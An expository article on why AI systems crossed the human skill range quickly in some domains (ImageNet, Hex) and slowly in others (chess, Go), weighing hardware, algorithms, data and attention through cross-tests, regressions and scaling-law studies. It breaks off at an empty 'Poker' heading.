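# Why AI crossed the human skill range quickly in some domains and slowly in others

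## What has to be explained and how causes can be separated

The human range of a task is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human at it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have crossed this range in many tasks since the 1950s, some much faster than others. The best programs took about half a century to cross it in chess and three years in a well-known test of image recognition. The usual explanations include faster computers, better programs, more data and sudden interest from funders. Most of these grew over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

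### Crossing times

In October 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, dated when AI crossed the human skill range in several domains, including Go, StarCraft and ImageNet. Go is an East Asian board game with far more possible positions than chess, and StarCraft is a real-time computer war game. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows.

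| Task | Range | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | beginner to superhuman | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | untrained to trained human | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

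Each date marks the best system of its year, regardless of its cost or who built it, and almost every date is open to dispute. For chess, the start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a 1957 program at beginner level, but AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). The end date could be 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But one match does not establish which player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts chose 2006, when the rating of the program Rybka passed Kasparov's. With 1997 as the end date, the crossing took 40 years instead of 49.

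Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments and had no ratings, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, bases the starting date on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki. Part of the evidence that a draughts program had reached beginner level by 1956 is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after a demonstration to shareholders. Grace (2020) treats this as a weak hint. In StarCraft, the end point depends on how the task is defined. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that the program compares less well with professionals if it is limited to issuing commands at human speed.

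The ImageNet figure needs the most care. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median of five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, as the untrained level. The trained level comes from a single annotator, who practised on a few hundred images and then had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody has spent a career on ImageNet as grandmasters do on chess, and even adults who have never seen the test have practised recognising objects all their lives, whereas chess beginners have hardly practised chess. The three years for ImageNet therefore cover a narrower range of skill than the 49 for chess. Image classifiers had also stayed below the untrained level for at least fourteen years before those three. They took about 17 years to get from LeNet, a pioneering classifier of 1998, to the trained level, which is probably the fairer number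 to compare with chess.

AI can also take a long time to cross a narrow part of the skill range. Automated systems for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, according to a summary in AI Impacts' *Articles by Aysja Johnson*. So the contrast in the table is smaller than it looks, but some of it is real.

### Terms

Most recent systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units, where each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train a network by showing it examples and changing the weights when it makes mistakes, rather than by writing the rules by hand. Pretraining is broad training on a very large body of text or other data, done before any specialised training.

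In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a reward signal. The reward is verifiable if an automatic check can supply it, such as running code to see whether it works. Practice takes few resources where there is a simulator, a program that reproduces the rules of the task. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system generates its own training games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves.

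Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is used for learning, while test-time compute is used to answer a question or choose a move. Deep Blue used nearly all of its compute during games, to search ahead through possible moves, and relied little on learning.

The usual measure of skill in two-player games is the Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they are reliable only among players who have faced each other or shared opponents.

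### What each cause predicts

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the best-known argument for hardware. Computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, and in chess, Go, speech and vision, methods that could use more of it beat methods that encoded researchers' own understanding. If hardware is the main cause, skill should rise smoothly with compute, and an old program should recover most of the later gains when run on a new machine. Hardware alone does not easily explain the differences between fields in the table, because chips became faster for every field at once. The explanation also requires that the fields need different amounts of compute, or that somebody in one of them suddenly bought much more. Sutton's argument is also partly about algorithms, because it depends on two families of method, search and learning, that can turn extra compute into skill.

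If a single insight is the cause, the new program should beat the old one by a wide margin on the same machine. A long series of small improvements would instead produce a steady climb in performance at fixed compute.

If attention is the cause, progress should be slow until money and people arrive, even if the ideas and machines were already available, and then jump. This is hard to test because money also buys compute and data. A well-funded team that wins with a huge training run is evidence for both explanations.

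The case for data rests on timing. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* examines six celebrated advances between 1994 and 2015 and finds that they came on average about eighteen years after the publication of their key algorithms but less than three years after their key datasets became available. If data is the limit, progress should come only once the dataset is available, and then quickly. The pattern is suggestive, but six selected successes are weak evidence, and someone had to choose the key datasets in hindsight. For Deep Blue, the essay picks a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, whereas Sutton credits massive search. For the Atari video games, the "dataset" is a set of games to practise on, which is closer to a simulator. The essay also leaves out datasets that led to nothing for years after they appeared.

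Three other causes concern the kind of practice a task allows. If self-play in a simulator matters most, AI should cross the human range quickly in games with exact rules and slowly in tasks where each attempt is time-consuming or dangerous. If verifiable rewards matter most, mathematics and programming should move ahead of work that only a person can judge. If general pretraining matters most, many skills should improve together when a larger model appears, including skills nobody specifically worked on.

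### Cross-tests, and why shares need not add up

The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware and software is a cross-test, which involves running an old program on new hardware and a new program on old hardware. Suppose an old chess program is rated 1500 on old hardware and 1900 on new hardware, while a new program is rated 1800 on the old hardware and 2600 on the new.

The total gain is 1,100 points. Changing the hardware first adds 400 points (1500 to 1900), which leaves 700 for the program. Changing the program first adds 300 (1500 to 1800), which leaves 800 for the hardware. The hardware's share is therefore 36% or 73% depending on the order, even though the four measurements are the same and contain no error. The two changes add 700 points separately, and the remaining 400 appear only when both are present. Averaging the two orders gives the hardware 600 points and the program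 500, but this is a convention for dividing the joint gain, which no measurement can attribute to either change alone.

Real programs behave like this. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. The solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They were given 200 formulas, with up to 900 seconds for each.

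| | Invented chess program (Elo) | SAT solvers (average solved, of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Old program, old hardware | 1500 | 53 |
| Old program, new hardware | 1900 | 80 |
| New program, old hardware | 1800 | 94 |
| New program, new hardware | 2600 | 191 |

Twenty years of hardware progress let the old solvers solve 27 more formulas and the new solvers 97 more. About half of the total gain of 138 formulas required both the new hardware and the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues compare the two middle rows and conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware, which is a fair reading of what each did alone.

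The result also depends on the program chosen. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, solved 37 and 93. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, did worse on the old computer than the two other new solvers. The experimenters suspect this was partly because it was tuned for modern machines.

Some gains can be divided cleanly between causes. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* repeats an often-quoted example from linear programming, a standard method of planning under constraints. A problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. The two factors multiply to give the total, whichever improvement is counted first, as long as a faster processor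 speeds up the old and new algorithms equally. Gains in Elo points or in the number of problems solved may not separate this way, because doubling the speed may add much more skill to one program than to another.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a design that takes this into account. It separates the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. One match measures how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on the machine it was built for. A second measures how much compute the old program needs to match the new one running on a modern machine. The first result isolates improvement at the task the old program was built for, and the second also includes adaptation to larger machines. Most published rates of software progress lie between the two.

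Cross-tests also have practical faults. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel, a strong chess program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against the modern program Stockfish, which shows that Stockfish is better but hardly by how much. Matches between versions of one program exaggerate the difference in strength. Stockfish's own tests show a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, compared with 379 on a list that includes many other programs.

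### Regressions, ablations and comparisons between domains

Old programs often no longer run, and nobody can afford to retrain every large neural network of the past. In these cases, researchers use regression, a statistical fit of performance against compute and date across many past systems, with the date standing in for better methods. If compute rises by nearly the same factor every year, the fit cannot easily separate its effect from that of better methods. Teams with more compute may also have better methods, so the fit may attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for such correlations could cut one estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold. Estimates can also depend on how performance is measured. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that an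 earlier estimate for image recognition was sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold.

An older objection to reading causes from such fits comes from the study of heritability. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that the split of variation between genes and environment depends on which genes and environments are present in the population studied. Similarly, if every team in a sample used the same chips, hardware would explain none of the differences in skill between their programs, even though no program could run without it.

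The standard regression also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects that assumption for AI training because algorithmic gains have been greater at large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A new algorithm would then not raise capability in a field short of compute until more compute became available.

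An ablation removes one component from a system and measures the loss in performance. This is closer to a controlled experiment than a regression is, but the result is specific to the system and scale tested. The effects of components also overlap. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combined components gave a 7.9-fold saving. Ablations are affordable only on small models, where they can miss improvements that mainly help large ones.

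The remaining method is to compare similar domains that differ in one suspected cause, such as two board games of which only one attracted a large team. Only this method gives direct evidence about the effects of attention and money, because nobody can remove those from a finished program. But domains never differ in only one respect. Sutton observes that Go repeated the pattern of chess about twenty years later. Go's need for more compute could explain the delay, but so could，equally well, a smaller number of people working on it, and the later field could also borrow methods from the earlier one. The choice of cases can also bias the result. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is attractive to study because its record is long and consistent, and that "an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress". A domain where a single idea took AI past humans within a year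 leaves no such record.

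## Chess: faster machines against better programs

Chess programs crossed the human range as computers examined more positions every decade and programmers found better ways to choose and judge those positions. Deep Blue relied mostly on speed, examining about 200 million positions a second. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) describes it as an IBM supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, running algorithms that are simple by today's standards. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the Deep Blue team planned its hardware around a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in speed adds about 200 Elo points. The cost of the machines used for top-level chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, even as programs kept improving.

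### Why exponential compute gives steady gains

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves and replies, then judging the positions at the ends of the branches. Each move by one side is called a ply. If every position offers b moves, looking d plies ahead means examining b^d positions. With ten moves per position, four plies require 10,000 positions and six require a million.

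Real programs skip most hopeless branches. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one ply deeper. Search depth therefore grows with the logarithm of compute.

In the 1970s, the developer of Belle, an early chess machine, tested how search depth affects playing strength by playing versions of it that differed only in depth against each other. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000. If each extra ply takes six times the compute, a doubling of compute adds about 77 points and a tenfold increase adds about 257. So when compute grows exponentially, the rating rises linearly.

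Belle gained less from each extra ply once its rating passed 2,000 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke's 2021 follow-up, found the same pattern in Stockfish 8, a modern program released in 2016. Hippke had Stockfish play itself with half as many positions per move, halving the number twelve times in all. The table groups the results into steps of four halvings.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost since the row above |
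|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.09 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

The same 16-fold cut in compute lowered the rating by about nine times as many points at the bottom as at the top. Matches between copies of one program exaggerate differences, and results vary by program. In similar tests, Houdini 3 kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions a move, a level at which Stockfish 8's gains had already flattened. Even so, extra compute adds much more strength within the human range than above it, so the share of progress due to faster machines among today's superhuman programs may be a poor guide to their share while programs were crossing the human range.

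### Sixty years of programs in one regression

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and search speeds for programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones come from computer championships because people could no longer test the best programs. A regression on 31 of the programs gives a rating of 1,078 plus 242 points for every tenfold increase in speed. The same method applied to 104 Go programs gives almost the same gain, 246 points.

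| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold increase in compute | 242 | 246 |
| Growth of compute, in powers of ten per year | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Elo points per year that this growth would produce | 34 | 74 |
| Elo points per year actually gained | 37.6 | 84 |
| Compute's share of the trend | 90% | 88% |
| Variance explained by compute | 88% | 49% |

The chess column suggests why the crossing took half a century. On the fitted line, a program reaches Kasparov's level of about 2,850 Elo by searching some 21 million positions a second, which is just over seven tenfold increases from one position a second. Search speed grew tenfold about every seven years, so the climb would take about 52 years, compared with 49 in AI Impacts' dating. The two figures agree partly because they describe much the same programs. Go programs improved about twice as fast per year as chess programs, and their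 compute also grew about twice as fast. That fits the hardware explanation, although the two games' Elo scales differ and the nearly equal gains per tenfold increase in compute may be a coincidence.

In the last two rows of the table, variance explained describes how closely individual programs lie to the fitted line. The share of the trend is the part of the average yearly gain that the slope would produce from the yearly growth in compute. The two figures are close in chess but far apart in Go, because Go programs with similar compute differed widely in strength. Their typical distance from the line was 396 points, compared with 180 in chess. This scatter lowers the variance explained without flattening the slope, so the 49% does not mean that compute produced half of the progress in Go. The 88% is also approximate, because it combines an average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s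 with the average growth in compute since 1990.

Neither measure separates hardware from software. The regression has no term for the date or the quality of the program, and better programs usually appeared on faster machines, so the 242 points include some of the gains from better programs. Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12% of the variance in chess to other causes such as algorithms, but elsewhere they describe compute's contribution as including "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their measure of compute in chess, positions per second, also depends on software. It rises when a programmer writes faster code for the same computer and falls when a program evaluates each position more thoroughly.

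An appendix to the study applies a stricter test, comparing the change in compute from one program to the next with the change in rating. Steady improvement in methods then goes into a constant term instead of the slope. The estimated gain in Go falls only slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. In chess it falls to 93, with a standard error of 55, so anything from zero to about 200 points is compatible with the data. At 93 points, compute would account for 13 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or about a third. The test probably underestimates the effect of compute, because noise in the speed estimates flattens the slope and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

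The case for reading the slopes as causal rests on other evidence. When engineers in these fields run experiments that change only the compute, results improve. Owners also paid for ever larger machines, which they would hardly have done if the machines made no difference. This evidence shows that compute helps, but not that it helps by 242 points.

### New programs on old machines

Cross-tests avoid the problem by holding either the hardware or the program fixed. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. The 2021 follow-up moved the date to 1997. It used measurements of Stockfish running on old processors, which is more direct than the first version's method of converting general processor ratings into chess speed.

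The programs people ran on desktop computers reached Kasparov's level only in about 2006. A program written in 2016 would have reached that level on desktop computers from about nine years earlier. Deep Blue also reached it about nine years before 2006, using special hardware and simpler software.

The nine-year figure is approximate. Hippke expects errors of a factor of a few in matching search speeds to years before 2000, and the tests gave Stockfish more memory than many old computers had. Modern programs also contain the results of modern compute. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* recommends removing opening books, endgame tables and learned rules for judging positions if producing them took more computation than the old programmers had available. Otherwise, some of the gain counted as software progress comes from hardware used before the game started.

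In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Hardware had become about eight times faster in the meantime, which Hippke valued at 189 points. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 50% using the 379-point gap on the independent rating list, or 30% using the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests.

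This division is wrong because the 379 points do not include the effect of faster hardware. The rating list comes from CCRL, a group of testers who use many different computers but adjust the thinking time so that each program gets the equivalent of 15 minutes for 40 moves on one reference processor. The list therefore compares programs on equal hardware. The total gain is 379 points from software plus 189 from hardware, so the share from compute is 189/568, or 33%. The same correction to Stockfish's own figure gives 189/820, or 23%.

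Measuring the gains in compute instead of Elo points gives a similar result. Better programs contributed a factor of 32 (five doublings) and faster hardware a factor of 8 (three doublings), so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

These results also show that the regression's slope for compute includes some software progress. If compute accounted for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, everything else would have added only about 230 points over 62 years, but Stockfish gained 379 points in eight years on equal hardware.

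The speed of hardware progress is uncertain. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Hippke estimated that over eight years software had added 700 points and hardware 375, and put the growth in compute at 400-fold. But at the 70 points per doubling that Hippke assumed, 375 points correspond to about 40-fold growth, and 400-fold growth would have added about 600 points. The later comparison used eightfold growth. Because these growth figures differ so much, the Stockfish tests support only the conclusion that software contributed more than hardware in recent years.

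### Programs designed for bigger machines

A chess program's advantage depends on the machine it runs on. On computers of the late 1980s, Stockfish 8 loses much of its lead over the programs of the time, because better programming helps less when a machine can examine so few positions. Programs based on neural networks depend even more on fast hardware. They can beat classical programs on modern machines, but Hippke found that the neural network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a mid-1990s processor.

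Christiano argues that much of what looks like better software is adaptation of this kind, because programmers write for the computers they have. A technique that doesn't help at 10,000 positions a move may help a great deal at ten million, and nobody in 1995 had much reason to look for it. Christiano's post illustrates the proposed cross-test with invented results for its two matches. The new program might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up. The improvement would then be 100-fold by the first match and 10,000-fold by the second, and both figures would be correct.

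Tests with real programs show the same pattern. Stockfish 8 could have matched Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, while twenty years of hardware progress cut the cost of compute by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware progress was therefore much larger than software progress when measured at the 1995 level of play, but smaller at the 2015 level, because no realistic amount of compute would make Fritz as strong as a modern program.

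The old standard is more relevant to the crossing, because the programs of 1957 to 2006 were still climbing through the human range. In that range, each doubling of compute improved play a great deal, and later software would have helped less than it does on today's machines. Hardware was therefore probably the larger cause of the crossing in chess, even though software has contributed more to the gains of programs that were already superhuman. The evidence is thinner for the earliest decades. Nobody has run a 1960s program against a modern one on both 1960s and modern machines, and Christiano expected comparisons with programs older than Fritz to be more uncertain.

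### Chess among other fields

Grace studied six areas in 2013: logical satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware would account for between half and two-thirds of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and the noisy evidence was consistent with half of that gain coming from hardware.

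The summary figure is better supported in some areas than in others. Chess, Go and physics simulations have estimates of about half, but the physics examples came from reports meant to show off fast software. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but Grace could not tell how much of this came from hardware. Grace treats many of the estimates as optimistic because people tend to publish histories of algorithms that improved quickly.

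Chess rating histories can also easily mislead. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a long-running rating list, moved to computers with four times as many cores and processors twice as fast. Its top rating jumped, but a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead in the same update, and lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped at about that time. Grace concludes that both the new hardware and the new program contributed. The new computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points, which is modest for such a large increase in speed and fits the flattening seen at high ratings.

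Apart from this jump, progress was smooth from year to year, which is evidence against a single decisive insight. One commenter on Christiano's post describes progress as an accumulation of small, chess-specific tricks, such as compact ways of storing positions and better rules for judging them. Sharing these tricks does not seem to have sped up progress. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading program of 2013, credited two open-source programs with much of its strength, but Grace found no general acceleration in the ratings.

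Hardware and algorithms improve at surprisingly similar rates, even though a few very large companies develop chips in a coordinated way, while algorithms mostly come from small groups that copy and adjust each other's work. One explanation is that better hardware drives algorithmic progress. Programmers may have many promising ideas but too little compute to test them, or they may already know better methods that help only on larger machines. Chess provides some evidence for the first possibility. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of very fast games, because long games would take too much time. A faster computer therefore lets them try more changes. If this explanation is right, the usual division of progress into hardware and software understates hardware's contribution, because some software gains are delayed effects of better hardware. It also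 predicts that algorithmic progress will slow down when hardware progress does.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Chess is the first example in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Most computer chess researchers were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov, and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which built-in knowledge helps for a while and satisfies the researchers, but progress then stalls until an approach that uses more computation breaks through.

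Hippke presents the Stockfish results as a test of this view, reading Sutton as crediting clever algorithms with a factor of two or less. Sutton's essay gives no such number. Its claim is about which kind of method wins as compute grows, and that is compatible with programs getting more out of each position they search. The cross-tests do refute the stronger claim that software hardly mattered, because improvements in programs since the 1990s were equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute.

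The later history of chess only partly fits Sutton's argument. Rules and tricks specific to chess kept adding strength for two decades after Deep Blue, although Sutton expects such methods to stall. But they worked by making search more productive rather than replacing it. AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play, beat Stockfish before Stockfish adopted a neural network for judging positions in 2020. Learning eventually replaced hand-written knowledge, as Sutton would expect, but only after that knowledge had carried programs far beyond the human range.

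The roboticist Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly objected that learning systems only move the human contribution elsewhere. People design the structure of a network, choose how to train it and label the examples. Networks for recognising images, for instance, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and learning this from examples would take many times more computation. Brooks does not use Deep Blue as an example, but its 480 chess chips also had human knowledge of the task built into them.

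Brooks and Sutton disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton objects to building in what people know about a subject, but accepts general assumptions such as the one about position in a picture. The first commenter on Brooks's reply thinks both are right, and that the difficulty is building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Nobody has a general method for doing this, so chess programmers had to find out which knowledge helped by playing thousands of games.

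The other objection, from Brooks, is that a lesson drawn from decades of ever cheaper computation may not hold once chips stop improving so quickly. He argues that the fair comparison is the total cost of a solution, including energy and human work. The regression by Thompson and colleagues lends some support to this. If every 242 points require ten times the compute, steady progress is affordable only while the price of compute keeps falling exponentially. At a constant price, each further 242 points would cost ten times as much as the last, unless better programs made up the difference.

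## Hex: what extra compute buys in training and in play

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) isolates the effect of compute by keeping the method fixed and varying only the compute and the difficulty of the game. The history of chess cannot isolate this effect, because programs and computers improved together. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same at every board size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

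Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network plays against itself with the help of a tree search and learns from those games. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Training took about 500 hours of graphics card (GPU) time. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games.

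Elo ratings normally measure only relative skill, but on small Hex boards they can be anchored to perfect play. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero. The best networks matched MoHex. On the 9×9 board, this took just under three hours of training on one graphics card.

### Four readings of one curve

For each board, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached at each level of training compute. The resulting curve is flat at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. With b for the board size and C for training compute in FLOP, the fitted lines are:

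- random play = 570 − 270b
- climb = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430b − 4400

The predicted rating is the value of the climb, but never below random play or above zero.

Jones concludes from the fit that ten times more training compute adds about 500 Elo points. According to the same fit, each step up in board size requires 7 times more compute for perfect play and 4 times more for any improvement over random play. Each step also widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points.

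Two of the four published figures follow from the fitted lines, the 500 points per tenfold increase in compute and the factor of 7 (10^(430/510) is 7.0). For the other two, the lines give a factor of about 2 instead of 4, and a gap that widens by 270 points per step instead of 500. The published figures also conflict with each other. If each step multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and the compute needed to start learning by 4, the range between them widens by a factor of 1.75, which adds about 124 points rather than 500. The table below therefore uses the fitted lines.

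| Board | Rating of random play | FLOP before learning shows | FLOP for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 13×13 (extrapolated) | −2,940 | 7 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

Going from 9×9 to 13×13 takes four steps, so the compute for perfect play rises by a factor of 7⁴, or about 2,400. Three hours on one card become 7,200 hours, or 300 days, which is about fourteen times the study's entire training budget.

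### Why larger games fall later

Every row of the table uses the same method, but the compute needed for perfect play rises more than 100,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9 boards. The compute used by leading chess programs grew tenfold about every seven years. At that pace, a 2,400-fold increase takes about 24 years. AI can therefore master one game decades after another, even if researchers use the same ideas and give both games equal attention.

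For the human range this is probably an overestimate, because champions do not play perfectly. The compute needed to stay a fixed number of points above random play only roughly doubles with each step, or 18-fold over four steps. On a larger board, the best human is probably further above random play and further below perfect play, so matching that person should take 18 to 2,400 times more compute, or 9 to 24 years at the chess rate. Jones did not rate human players, so the data cannot narrow this range.

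Jones also looked for sudden jumps in the curves, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight, but there were none. Progress that is smooth in compute can still be very fast in time. On the 9×9 board, going from random to perfect play takes about a 4,400-fold increase in compute, which one training run covers in three hours. Chess programs got a comparable increase only as chips became faster.

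### How far the curve can be trusted

Extrapolation worked well within Hex. Jones fitted the curve to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as the fit included more boards. But all these tests used boards no larger than 9×9 and one family of networks.

The slope differs in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero systems on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate quarters of the board. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 1,000 points takes about 35,000 times more compute, compared with about 90 times at the Hex rate. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it may lie in the games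 or in the networks, since Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks while Neumann and Gros varied only width.

The advantage from doubling compute varies between games, which counts against a general rule. In Hex, a network with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. It would win equally often if each player drew as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number won, so Jones wondered whether Hex comes down to picking the best from a pool of strategies. In Connect Four and Pentago, double the compute gives an expected score of only about 59%.

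Neumann and Gros are cautious about applying their results to chess and Go. Their rule for the best network size implies that DeepMind's AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero used networks up to 100 times too small. Either the rule fails for these larger games, or DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute. Small networks do need less time per move, though.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) suggests why the gains are so regular. If you rank board positions by how often they occur, frequency falls roughly in proportion to one over the rank, as it does for words in a language (Zipf's law). This pattern arises because all games share a few opening positions and then branch out. Networks learn the common positions best, and larger networks also learn rarer ones, each of which matters less often. Changing how randomly the networks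 chose their moves changed the frequency pattern and the slope together, which supports the explanation. The explanation is still incomplete, because it links frequency to prediction errors and not directly to Elo.

In the same experiments, extrapolating from small networks failed badly for two games. In draughts and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell, and this decline could not be predicted from the small networks' results. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same late positions keep coming up. The largest Oware networks got better at these easy endings but lost some of what they had learned about openings. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker in draughts. Chess and Go may not have this problem, because their games do not converge on a small set of endings.

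### Search as a substitute for training

Jones's networks searched 64 positions per move during training. In a further test on the 9×9 board, Jones varied this number from 1 to 512 during play. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a network could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, cutting the search from 64 positions to one requires about 34 times as much training compute, and cutting it from 512 to one requires about 200 times as much.

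Jones had thought test-time compute was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests that this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. AlphaZero's training also teaches the network to choose immediately the moves that a search would have found, which reduces the searching needed in each later game. Extra compute is therefore better used on search for a single match, but on training for millions of games.

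Compute in training and compute in play can replace each other only up to a point. Each network's rating levels off as its search grows. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four networks of different sizes the same compute per move and found that larger networks played better only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, evaluating each position used so much of the compute that too little remained for search.

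Chess shows how far training can go towards replacing search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to judge moves without searching ahead. To produce its training data, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched for a twentieth of a second on each of 15.3 billion moves, or 8,864 days in total on one processor. The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess.

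Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. These ratings are on a different scale from the 2895.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its teacher Stockfish 16 | 2299 | 2711 |

The network stayed 412 points behind its teacher. Doubling its size from 136 to 270 million weights had added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take better designs or training methods rather than larger scale.

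The other two rows each compare one network with and without a 400-step search. If each step takes about as much compute as running the network once, search added 266 points per tenfold increase in compute for AlphaZero and 218 for Leela. The regression on historical chess programs gave 242. Only the search changed in these comparisons, so the similar figures give some support for reading the historical slope as an effect of compute. The support is limited because these programs search differently from the older ones.

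### Poker

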